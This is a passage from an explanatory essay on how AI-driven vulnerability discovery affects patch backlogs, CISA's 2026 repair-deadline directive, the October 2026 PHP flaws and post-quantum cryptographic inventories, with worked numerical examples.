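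Researchers were trying to make such estimates long before AI could find flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla reasoned that a release of a program contains a fixed number of flaws, so if researchers are using them up, discoveries should slow as the release ages. He took four releases from a US government database, each with between 39 and 111 known flaws: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0.

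Rescorla fitted a straight line and a decay curve to the discoveries in each release and found no significant decline in any release. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the four years he examined, 1997 to 2000, only 1999 had flaws whose discovery rate clearly declined. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. This does not show that the rate was constant, because with so few flaws per program, random variation could easily hide a modest decline.

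The result mattered because publishing a flaw exposes everyone who has not yet patched, even to attackers who would never have found it themselves. Let C_pub be the damage from attacks after publication, C_priv the extra damage if attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, and p the probability that they would find it. On Rescorla's assumptions, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

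p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If C_pub is $100 million and C_priv is $25 million, finding a flaw does more good than harm only if p, the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw, is above 80%. In a program with a huge number of flaws, that chance is small, so finding one may do more harm than good. AI weakens this argument, even if it never exhausts the flaws, because it makes rediscovery more likely.

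In *Paper announcement*, a reply on a security mailing list, Whelan (2004) described a sailor bailing out a sinking ship. Water flows in at a constant rate and the level doesn't fall, so the sailor decides that bailing has no effect and goes off to trim the sails. This is a fair warning about a product that keeps receiving new code, but it doesn't apply to Rescorla's calculation. That calculation looked at fixed releases and assumed that patches added no flaws, so no water was coming in and bailing should have lowered the level.

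Two years later, in 2006, Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found that it did drop in at least one system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Rescorla had inferred the age of flaws from a database that often left out older affected versions. Ozment and Schechter instead went through the source code's history to find when each flaw had entered. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the code when that period began.

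Those 87 are the useful ones for measuring depletion, because later code could not add to their number. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Of seven statistical models, only one fitted the data acceptably. It estimated that researchers had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which implies that about 40 remained after seven and a half years. The flaws that were found took a median of at least 2.6 years to come to light.

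The weak point in Ozment and Schechter's evidence is that they had no record of how many people were searching for flaws, for how long, or how skilled they were. If researchers lost interest in old OpenBSD code, reports would fall even with plenty of flaws left. Effort can greatly affect such counts. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people committing security fixes moved in proportion to the number of fixes.

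Ozment and Schechter's study also left out flaws that nobody could find at the time. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) describes code he added to OpenBSD in November 1998 that compared two numbers incorrectly. The date matches the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found this year. If it is the same flaw, it was in OpenBSD for almost the whole period the study covered without affecting the study's figures.

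*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data, both ending in 2020. It found that both systems became more secure with age, though newer code was not necessarily safer than old code. After Mythos Preview arrived, Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold. These findings are compatible if each generation of tools can find only some of the flaws. People and their fuzzers were running out of flaws they could find, and a stronger tool brought more within reach.

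### The counts from 2026

Aldasoro and colleagues, who reported the jump at Firefox, left open whether the number of fixes would stay high or fall as the bugs ran out. They also counted almost 20 new critical CVEs a day between 1 April and 18 May, about twice the rate of the previous four years.

Later figures show no fall. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 CVE records in January and 16,949 in October. Security reports to curl in early April came in at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's weekly notes. At the end of April, Stenberg wrote that the curves on the project's graphs of bug fixes "do not seem to even start to fall yet". In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, he announced that the release of 14 October would fix 22 security flaws. He had brought the release forward by a few weeks because one of the flaws was serious.

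Flaws in old code are better evidence, for the same reason as in the OpenBSD study. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that were at least ten years old and rated critical or high. From July to October, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these per month as in 2025. They see no sign of exhaustion so far, but outside the Linux kernel they know the age of only 2 to 3% of flaws. Half a year is also very early to judge. Discoveries would rise at first whether or not the supply of flaws would eventually run out, so these figures are evidence against a short surge but little evidence for or against an endless one.

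More searchers will produce more reports even from a shrinking pool of flaws. In the first ten months of 2026, CVE records credited 2.6 times as many different finders as a year earlier, across 2.1 times as many records. Makers could test more cleanly whether the pool is shrinking by running the same model over unchanged code every few months, with the same budget, and publishing how many new flaws it confirms each time.

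Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which the surge slowly passes, based partly on what happened after developers first adopted fuzzing and code audits. In that scenario, AI-credited findings halve every 10 to 24 months after the peak, so they would take between 20 months and four years to fall to a quarter of their peak level.

Meanwhile developers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and there is little good data on how many flaws it contains. Aldasoro and colleagues note that critical CVEs rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten in 2022–25, after the first AI coding tools came out. The software industry was also growing, so the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise. For AI-written patches, Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. They also cite OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partner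 organisations, which had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. That low rate suggests that few fixes visibly broke something, but it leaves out patches with new flaws that nobody has found yet.

### An illustrative model of the backlog

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why new flaws matter so much. Suppose a company's products contain 10,000 hidden flaws. Each month, AI tools find 10% of the flaws still hidden, the company fixes up to 600 known flaws, and its new code adds 100 hidden ones.

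In month 1 the tools find 1,000 flaws and the company fixes 600, which leaves a backlog of 400. The hidden pool drops to 9,000, and new code brings it back up to 9,100. So in month 2 the tools find 910, and the backlog grows by 310 to 710. As the pool shrinks, the tools find fewer flaws each month. In month 6 they find 631, and the backlog peaks at about 1,217. In month 7 they find 578, which is fewer than the company can fix, and the backlog starts to shrink. It clears in month 14.

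If new code adds 700 flaws a month, the start looks much the same, but the pool levels off at about 7,000, where the tools find 700 flaws a month and new code replaces all of them. The company still fixes 600 a month, so the backlog never clears.

| Month | Found (100 new a month) | Backlog (100 new a month) | Found (700 new a month) | Backlog (700 new a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
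| 2 | 910 | 710 | 970 | 770 |
| 6 | 631 | 1,217 | 877 | 2,006 |
| 12 | 382 | 458 | 794 | 3,353 |
| 14 | 329 | 0 | 776 | 3,714 |
| 24 | 180 | 0 | 727 | 5,161 |

If new code adds n flaws a month, the number found in month t is

n + (1,000 − n) × 0.9^(t − 1).

The second part shrinks toward zero, leaving n. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether new flaws arrive more slowly than the company can fix them. The size of the original pool affects how high the backlog climbs and how long it lasts, but a company with 100 new flaws a month will eventually clear any finite pool.

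In both cases, the company releases 600 fixes a month for the first 13 months. During that time, anyone who counts only fixes, as in the Firefox figures, can't tell which case they are looking at. The number of newly confirmed flaws differs between the two cases much earlier.

A real backlog would probably clear more slowly than the model predicts, because in the model all flaws are equally hard to fix. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that companies fix the easy ones first. The flaws that remain tend to be in the basic design. They are hard to fix because so much else depends on them, and they are often valuable to attackers for the same reason. One exception is a memory error in a program that reads files from strangers, which is usually easy to fix but very useful to an attacker.

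### What a more capable model does

A better AI model may simply find flaws faster. If each month the tools find 20% of the hidden flaws and 100 new ones appear, the backlog peaks at about 4,010 and clears in the nineteenth month. While there is a backlog, the company removes 600 flaws a month at either speed of discovery, so faster discovery moves flaws from the hidden pool to the company's list sooner but does not change the total number in its products.

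That can still help, since the company can fix the most dangerous flaws first. But an attacker may steal the list, just as one may steal a ranked cryptographic inventory. Sistany argues that the list is worth more to an attacker than the source code.

A better model may also find flaws that earlier ones could not recognise, which is Blessing's worry. Suppose that in month 15, just after the backlog has cleared, a new model brings another 5,000 old flaws within reach. This causes a second, smaller backlog, which peaks at about 428 in month 18 and clears in month 23. If a new model exposed another 3,600 old flaws every six months, however, the company would face an average of 700 flaws a month (600 old ones and 100 from new code), and would fall behind for as long as this continued. The old flaws would eventually run out, but nobody knows how many there are.

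The same models can also write patches. If they raised the company's capacity from 600 fixes a month to 1,000, the original case would produce no backlog. They can write new code too. If the company used them to produce seven times as much code, with as many flaws per line, it would introduce 700 new flaws a month instead of 100. More code probably means more flaws, although Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant link in a comparison of only eight OpenBSD versions.

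### Which policy suits which case

Where makers can fix flaws faster than new ones arrive, a plan with deadlines, like those for the post-quantum transition, can work. The surge in the backlog is temporary, so temporary help is enough. If the company in the example could fix 800 flaws a month instead of 600, its backlog would peak at 339 and clear in the seventh month, after which it could let the extra staff go. Governments could pay for extra help on widely used open-source projects, and makers could pause work on new features. Users would need ways to protect exposed systems until the fixes arrived. A regulator could reasonably set an end date and ask how much of the backlog remained.

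With 700 new flaws a month, the same extra staff would clear the backlog in month 29, but it would start growing again as soon as they left, so an end date for the whole backlog is useless. A regulator can still limit how long each dangerous flaw stays open, but repair needs permanent funding, and the best way to ease the repair workload is to reduce the number of new flaws. If the company halved that number to 350 a month, it would clear its backlog in month 24 with no extra repair staff.

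The best-supported way to do this is to write new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent mistakes like the overwritten memory in the video library. Lbath and colleagues report that such mistakes made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Makers can also scan new code before release and delete code they don't need. One company used an AI model to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that a stranger can reach before logging in. Deleting code also removes flaws that current models can't find, which offers some protection against future models.

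A mature library that changes little may be close to the 100-flaw case, while a browser with new features every month may be closer to the other. Regulators could find out which case a product is closer to by asking its maker to report the age of the code containing each newly confirmed flaw. If most of the flaws are in old code, the maker is working through a stock that can run down, and a deadline is realistic. If most are in code from the past year, the maker needs to change how it writes software.

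## Repair deadlines

A government can limit how long each dangerous flaw stays unrepaired on its own computers, even if AI never stops finding new ones. On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to do so under Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The directive gives every known vulnerability a repair deadline, ranging from three days to the affected machine's next major upgrade.

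### Four questions

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers who use AI may leave defenders even less time between a patch and the first attack. Agencies therefore have to repair the riskiest flaws first and may put off the rest. The deadline for each flaw on each machine depends on four questions:

1. Can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue of flaws that attackers have used?
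3. Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to running the exploit?
4. Does the exploit give total control of the software, or only partial control?

For every CVE, CISA publishes whether it is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them total or partial control. An exploit that only rarely gives total control counts as partial. The agency that runs a machine has to work out whether it is exposed, because that depends on how the agency has set it up. A server that anyone on the internet can connect to is exposed, even if it is in the agency's own basement. A server in a commercial data centre is not exposed if only the agency's private network can reach it.

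CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers:

| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
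| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

Every listed flaw has a deadline of two weeks or less, wherever the machine is. An unlisted flaw has a three-day deadline only if the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated and the attacker gains total control.

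Several security vendors describe the forensic tier too broadly. Tenable applies it to every listed flaw that gives an attacker total control, and Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* does the same. But if such a flaw is on a machine that is not exposed and attackers can't automate the exploit, the agency has 14 days to fix it and no forensic duty.

According to Delinea, another vendor, CISA estimates that about 1% of vulnerability instances will get a three-day deadline and about 60% can wait for an upgrade. An instance is one flaw on one machine. The remaining instances, roughly 39%, would be due in 14 or 60 days.

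The directive does not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require those services to follow matching rules by 7 December 2026, the day the directive's 180-day preparation period ends.

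### The clock and the forensic check

The time allowed for repairing a flaw starts when CISA adds it to the catalogue. For example, CISA listed two flaws in the web language PHP on Monday 26 October and gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to repair them.

For unlisted flaws, CERT/CC's table gives the number of days but not when the count starts, which can matter as much. If an agency scans its machines once a month and counts from the day a scan detects the flaw, a 14-day deadline can leave a machine vulnerable for six weeks.

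A patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed, so in the most serious cases CISA (2026) also requires agencies to do a forensic check for an earlier compromise. Delinea tells customers to finish this check before they patch, but CERT/CC's definition requires both steps without specifying an order. Patching first can destroy evidence, because a restart wipes the machine's memory, but investigating first leaves the flaw open for longer. An agency can avoid most of this conflict by copying the memory and logs, patching the machine, and then examining the copies.

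### One flaw on two servers

Suppose a flaw in a common web program lets a stranger take full control of any server that runs it, and attackers can automate the attack. An agency uses the program on its public website and on an internal server that holds staff records. Once the repair period begins, the agency has three days to fix the website and 60 days to fix the internal server.

On day 20, CISA learns that attackers are using the flaw and adds it to the KEV catalogue. The agency now has three days to patch the internal server instead of the 40 it had left, and must also check the server for intruders. If the agency still hasn't patched the website, that fix is already 17 days late.

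If the attack works only when an employee opens a malicious file, attackers can't reliably automate it. The agency then has 14 days to fix the public server and can leave the internal one until its next major upgrade, which may be years away. If the flaw is later added to the KEV list, the agency has three days to fix the public server and two weeks to fix the internal one. It therefore needs to track the flaws it has put off, because a listing can make thousands of them urgent at once.

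Under the two directives that 26-04 replaced, the agency would have had different deadlines. BOD 19-02, from 2019, covered only internet-facing systems and relied on severity scores. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical flaw and 30 days to fix one rated high, counted from its detection. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from 2021, created the KEV catalogue. It normally gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE dated from before 2021, whether or not strangers could reach the machine. For the automatable flaw, assuming a critical rating, the change looks like this:

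| Server and status of the flaw | 2019 and 2021 directives | 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Public, not in KEV | 15 days | 3 days |
| Internal, not in KEV | No deadline | 60 days |
| Public, in KEV | About two weeks | 3 days and forensic check |
| Internal, in KEV | Two weeks | 3 days and forensic check |

Severity scores led agencies to prioritise many flaws that attackers never used, while the KEV catalogue listed flaws only after attackers had used them. The new directive keeps the catalogue but can also require a fast repair before the first known attack. According to Compliance Hub, a site for compliance staff, CISA applied this approach to old flaws it listed in August 2026. Agencies got three days to fix a 2019 flaw that lets attackers run code on Microsoft's SQL Server database, and two weeks to fix a 2015 flaw that attackers can use only if they already have access to the machine.

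### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case shows how long a flaw can exist before a deadline applies to it. Roughly 70% of websites use PHP, a server-side programming language. According to the PHP Foundation's account, reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the history of one of the two flaws goes back to an outside security audit in 2024. PHP's engineers could not agree on a repair because each option risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash them, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a takeover, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

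In 2026 researchers scanned PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August a researcher at the security firm Calif reported two flaws in it and made clear how serious they were. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws. With so many people able to find them, the PHP Foundation could not count on the flaws staying secret for long, and it made fixing them its top priority.

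The patch came out 71 days later, on 21 October. By then, rumours had been spreading on social media for two days, and Calif had published a video of its exploit by mistake. According to the Foundation, the software firm Chainguard, which had received the patch early so that it could prepare, released it hours before everyone else. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, before the rumours began. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That fits these dates, but attackers also found the flaws before the patch was ready.

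On the day of the release, CISA told all organisations to patch immediately, though it had not yet seen any exploitation (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline. On 24 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity saw an attack succeed on honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. He stressed that their configuration favoured the attacker and that the result did not measure how reliable the exploit would be elsewhere. CISA listed both flaws two days later. It counts failed attempts as active exploitation (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*), so a listing doesn't mean that anyone has lost data.

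The 29 October deadline came eight days after the patch. If the new table had already been binding, CISA's answer on automation would have set the deadline for agencies to fix public servers before the listing. Assuming the clock started on release day, that deadline would have been 24 October for a "yes" and 4 November for a "no". The listing would then have brought the later date forward by six days. CISA could have defended either answer, because experts were still arguing that week about whether a reliable exploit existed.

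There appears to be no public count of how many agencies met the deadline, and Greig reports that it is unclear how many federal systems use PHP at all. Worldwide, the scanning company Censys counted 42 million PHP services on the internet, and more than 10 million of them had a patch within about six days. The Hacker News' *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Two PHP2Shell Flaws Enabling Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that 32.51 million were still running affected versions.

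Many of those services had no patch to install. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive one. Owners of these systems have to either upgrade to a newer version of PHP, which may break the website, or take the system offline. Small organisations are likely to be slowest to respond. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, quotes a consultant who saw large companies patching immediately and expected smaller businesses without security budgets to suffer most.

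The feared wave of break-ins had not happened by 27 October. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a report that linked the flaws to an intrusion at a European government agency, and Sophos, another security firm, retracted a claim of successful exploitation. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, noted growing scrutiny of security researchers whose warnings had been slow to come true. The exploit may rarely work, or defenders may have patched or disconnected the best targets in time. The lack of break-ins does not show that a three-day deadline was unnecessary, because CISA had to set a deadline before anyone knew which explanation was right.

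### Can organisations meet the deadlines?

Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Tenable cites this fall in its guide to the directive. The median repair time rose from 32 days to 43, but that figure presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, since most were still not fully remediated when the study ended.

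The median can lengthen even when teams spend no more time on each repair, because flaws spend longer in the queue when more of them arrive. Suppose a team repairs one flaw a day. If ten arrive at once, it has fixed half of them by day 5. If 18 arrive at once, it doesn't reach the halfway point until day 9, although each repair still takes one day.

The share of listed flaws that an organisation repairs can also fall while the number of repairs rises. The following example uses Verizon's percentages with invented totals. If an organisation had 100 listed flaws in the first year and fixed 38%, it made 38 repairs and left 62 flaws open. If it had 200 the next year and fixed 26%, it made 52 repairs and left 148 open.

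A team with a long queue can still meet a three-day deadline if it moves urgent repairs to the front. In the example with 18 flaws, the team can finish fixing the most dangerous one on day 1, and each of the others waits at most a day longer. The plan looks feasible because CISA estimates that only 1% of instances need this treatment.

Yet Verizon's figures already describe flaws on a priority list. The public KEV catalogue showed which flaws attackers were using, and organisations still left most of them partly or wholly unrepaired. Most private companies had no legal duty to follow the catalogue, so federal agencies may do better. But while the old directive required agencies to report their progress, it had no penalties for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A tighter deadline will achieve little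 unless agencies have the staff to meet it and CISA can see which of them have missed it.

### When a patch does the damage

Administrators have good reasons to test patches before installing them everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and hospital appointments. The update changed how the product detected attacks rather than fixing a vulnerability, but it shows the risk of sending a change to every customer at once. PHP's engineers had delayed their repair partly because they feared this kind of damage.

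Whether testing is worth the wait depends on the chance of an attack in the meantime. Suppose that installing a patch immediately has a 2% chance of taking down a website, at a cost of $1 million, and that two weeks of testing would cut the chance to 0.5%. Testing would then save an average of $15,000 in outage costs. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.3 percentage points.

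Two weeks of delay probably adds far more risk than that for a public server with a flaw that attackers are already using. It may add less for an internal server with a flaw that nobody has exploited. This difference in risk is the best argument for setting different deadlines for different flaws, as the new directive does, rather than a uniform two weeks.

Three days is still short for organisations used to 30 to 60 days. A team could test a patch on the first day, install it on a tenth of its machines on the second, and finish on the third if nothing breaks. This works only if the team can quickly undo a bad update. If it can't, a mitigation such as disconnecting the machine can give the team more time to test, but the PHP shutdowns show that taking government websites offline also stops citizens from using them.

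### Flaws deep inside a network

A ranking that gives so much weight to exposure and known attacks can leave a dangerous internal flaw until last. CISA's table scores each flaw on its own, but attackers often combine them. Suppose a public server has a flaw that gives partial control, and an internal server behind it has one that gives total control. Neither flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and attackers can't reliably automate attacks on either. The agency has 60 days to fix the public server and can leave the internal one until its next major upgrade. An attacker who uses the first flaw to get inside and the second to take over the internal server may do as much harm as one who exploits a single flaw in the three-day tier.

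AI makes this weakness more serious because models can carry out long attacks of this kind on their own, as AISI's range tests showed. Better models may also change CISA's answer on whether an attack can be automated. If an unlisted flaw gives an attacker total control and a new model makes the attack automatable, the deadline falls from 14 days to three on an exposed machine, and from the next upgrade to 60 days on an internal one. CISA's answers will go out of date unless it reviews them as models improve.

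Agencies can't repair everything at once. In the example with 100,000 instances, giving the 60,000 deferred ones a 60-day deadline would add 1,000 repairs a day. Some of that work would take effort away from fixing flaws on public servers, where most attackers have to start. Agencies can protect against combined attacks with less work by limiting which machines can connect to each other and by treating a few central systems, such as the servers that hold everyone's passwords, as if they were exposed. The directive sets maximum times, so agencies can fix those systems sooner. VulnCheck, a vulnerability-data company, notes that agencies must repair each flaw "as quickly as possible" within the limit.

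CISA also adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only after someone has tried to exploit it, so the listing comes late. The three-day tier for unlisted flaws partly solves this on public machines. On internal machines, no unlisted flaw has a deadline shorter than 60 days, so a shorter deadline still depends on another organisation being attacked first and someone noticing.

### Attacks that come before the fix

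A deadline for installing patches can't protect a machine before the patch exists. Attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws at least four days before the release, so even an agency that updated within an hour of it would have been vulnerable during that time. CERT/CC's table has no separate category for flaws that have no patch or for flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

The forensic check helps with this problem after the fact, because an agency that patches on time but finds an intruder can remove them before they steal more data. Until it patches, the agency can only use mitigations. For PHP, CISA advised organisations that couldn't update immediately to take their systems offline, and said that web application firewalls, which filter incoming requests, might give some temporary protection.

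The deadline is still useful despite such attacks, because most victims don't face the first one. In the PHP case, Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. By then, every attacker could study the fix, and millions of servers had yet to install it. A fast update would have protected them from nearly all of the attempts. As the time between a patch's release and a working exploit shrinks, more of the remaining risk falls in the period before the patch, which only the software's maker can shorten.

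### A clock for each flaw

A post-quantum deadline applies to a whole class of systems, and an agency can plan for it years ahead. If the agency has 1,000 systems to migrate in four years, it needs to finish 250 a year, and it can budget for the staff and equipment. Under Directive 26-04, each new finding starts a separate repair period. The agency can't know in November how many findings there will be in December, so it has to keep enough people ready for a week with many of them.

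Spare capacity becomes much more important as the number of findings grows. Suppose a team can handle two three-day repairs a week and receives one a week on average. If they arrive independently and at random, three or more will arrive in about 8% of weeks, or four weeks a year. If AI doubles the average to two a week, the team could still keep up with the average, but three or more would arrive in about 32% of weeks, or 17 weeks a year, which is four times as many overloaded weeks.

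Progress on repairs is also harder to measure than progress on the post-quantum transition. An agency that has moved 700 of its 1,000 systems to post-quantum encryption is 70% done, but one that met 70% of its repair deadlines last month may meet 40% this month, because the new deadlines concern different flaws. An agency can also meet every short deadline while the number of flaws waiting for an upgrade keeps growing. CISA would need to track the share of repairs finished on time and the number and age of those postponed.

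The "next major upgrade" tier is the closest to a post-quantum deadline, because it ties many repairs to one planned change. But the date depends on the agency's upgrade schedule, so if a machine has no planned upgrade, its flaws can stay open indefinitely unless CISA lists them. CISA could fix this by setting a deadline for the upgrade itself, as the post-quantum plans do for old encryption. An agency can set a date to stop using PHP 8.1, for example, because it already knows that PHP's developers won't fix new flaws in that version, even though it can't predict what those flaws will be.

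## Inventories of software and cryptography

To meet a deadline for dropping PHP 8.1, an agency first has to find every machine that runs it. Many large organisations can't, because they have bought software from hundreds of suppliers over decades and nobody kept a full list. Incomplete records also make it slower to replace old encryption, so regulators ask organisations for an inventory before they ask them to migrate.

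### One entry in a cryptographic inventory

Young (2022), in *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a White House budget-office memo also known as M-23-02, told federal agencies to list their important systems that use encryption a quantum computer could break. An entry for a benefits agency's website might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System identifier | A code that doesn't reveal what the system does or where it is |
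| Importance | High impact |
| Algorithms, key lengths and purposes | 256-bit elliptic curve for agreeing on keys, 2,048-bit RSA for signatures |
| Software and maker | Commercial web server, with the vendor's name |
| Operating system | Name and version |
| Host | Commercial cloud, with the provider's name |
| Data | Benefit claims, confidential for 30 years |

The last row gives x in Mosca's inequality, the number of years the data must stay secret. The maker's name matters because the agency usually can't replace the algorithm on its own and has to wait for that company's update.

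Agencies had to list an old algorithm even if a system kept it only for visitors with outdated software, since an attacker may be able to trick two computers into choosing it. They could leave out algorithms that were no longer in use. Young also encouraged them to list any public-key algorithm that experts were not certain was safe.

### Five ways to look

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers first tell each other which algorithms they support, and then settle on one. A scanner on the network can read this exchange and record the choice. It can't see how a program encrypts a file before sending it, or how a door lock checks its own start-up code. Ivezic's *PQC Migration* (2026) compares five methods, each with gaps of this kind:

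| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Algorithms that computers agree on when they connect | Cryptography inside devices or inside encrypted traffic |
| Code analysis | Calls to encryption libraries | Settings that take effect only when the program runs |
| Monitoring program on each machine | Cryptography on computers the organisation manages | Industrial equipment, connected devices and suppliers' machines |
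| Scan from outside | Public websites and services | Everything inside the network |
| Supplier questionnaire | Products the customer can't inspect | Whatever the supplier leaves out |

Ivezic runs a consultancy that sells this work, so he has an interest in stressing how hard it is. But the gaps he describes follow from how each method works. He gives no data for his estimate that outside scans cover less than a tenth of an organisation's cryptography, so that claim has less support.

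An organisation can fill some gaps by combining methods. Code analysis might show that a payroll program can use either RSA or an elliptic curve, and a network scan would then show which one it uses. Neither method helps much with the built-in software of a medical device. Ur Rehman's *Why Cryptographic Discovery Matters for Post-Quantum Security* cites an estimate that organisations can find 60 to 80% of the cryptography in the most deeply embedded systems, though the share depends heavily on the manufacturer's cooperation. For these systems, the main source is the manufacturer's documents, and scans can check only parts of them.

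Inventories also go out of date quickly, since a supplier's update can change an algorithm overnight. Ivezic therefore advises organisations to scan continuously and to start migrating their most exposed systems before the inventory is complete. He adds that every organisation he has worked with found problems unrelated to quantum computers, such as expired certificates and RSA keys of only 1,024 bits, and fixing these improves security immediately.

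### The US federal inventory

Agencies had to submit their first inventories by 4 May 2023, and a new one every year until 2035. The inventories covered much the same priority systems as Vought's later memo. A month after each inventory, agencies had to submit an estimate of migration costs. The U.S. Congress also required agencies by law to keep a current inventory.

About a month after the first deadline, a reporter asked more than 20 agencies whether they had met it. According to FedScoop's *Are federal agencies’ post-quantum cryptography preparations on track?*, several agencies, including the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce, said they were up to date. Agriculture and Education could not share an update, and the Treasury did not reply. The public could not tell whether the agencies that gave no update had met the deadline.

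By July 2024, agencies were delivering inventories every year. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024), written for Congress, explains that automated tools may not cover a whole network or work with every system. Agencies therefore also had to do a manual inventory, in which staff researched each piece of hardware and software. The White House's cyber office used the agencies' figures to project that migrating the priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, which OMB called a rough estimate. If an agency's inventory misses a system, the agency's cost estimate will be too low.

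*Quantum Computing* (2026), published in October by GAO, the congressional audit office, reports that none of 24 large agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory practices that GAO had drawn from budget-office guidance. GAO attributes this partly to a shortage of cryptography expertise and partly to missing procedures for making inventories and estimating costs. Agencies also lacked plans for testing the new algorithms. GAO made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies, twelve of which agreed with theirs.

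GAO issued a confidential version of the audit in September 2025 and spent the next year preparing one it could publish, so agencies may have improved in the meantime. But in May, FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported that, according to experts, many agencies still could not say with confidence what kind of cryptography protected their systems.

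Vought wrote in June 2026 that agencies had already used their inventories to identify old systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. But his schedule sets aside 2026 and 2027 for more inventory work, which fits the auditors' findings better. Agencies have submitted inventories every year for more than three years and are still building them. If a government waits until AI finds a flaw before ordering a software inventory, the inventory will arrive far too late to help with that flaw.

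### Fourteen months in one company

*Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability* (Zelenovic, Taghizadeh et al., 2026) describes how a large, unnamed European company that handles post, digital identity and payments searched its own systems for cryptography. Over 14 months, the company scanned 24,350 machines and other endpoints and catalogued 87,200 certificates, the files that tie a public key to its owner. It started with its most valuable systems and then expanded, because scans can disrupt running services.

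The company then put its findings into a register based on Mosca's inequality, assuming a capable quantum computer would arrive in eight years. Its store of customer identity documents must stay confidential for 15 years and would take four to migrate. The total of 19 years exceeds eight, so the store is exposed. Its public web portal needs five years of secrecy and two of migration, a total of seven, so the portal is not exposed.

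To rank the entries, Zelenovic and colleagues calculate

priority = 0.4 × importance + 0.4 × exposure + 0.2 × weakness of evidence.

Importance and exposure each range from 1 to 3, and weakness of evidence from 0 to 2. The identity store has the top scores for importance and exposure, and the evidence about it is strong, so its priority is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0 = 2.4. An old mainframe that settles payments has the same importance and exposure, but the company knows little about its cryptography, so its priority is 2.8. It makes sense to rank a poorly understood system higher because its migration may take longer than expected. The company's first task for the mainframe was to find someone to take responsibility for it.

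The register still depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. One system that connects the company to its partners needs eight years of secrecy and three years for migration. The formula gives a clear yes for that total of 11 years, but the register lists the system as "borderline".

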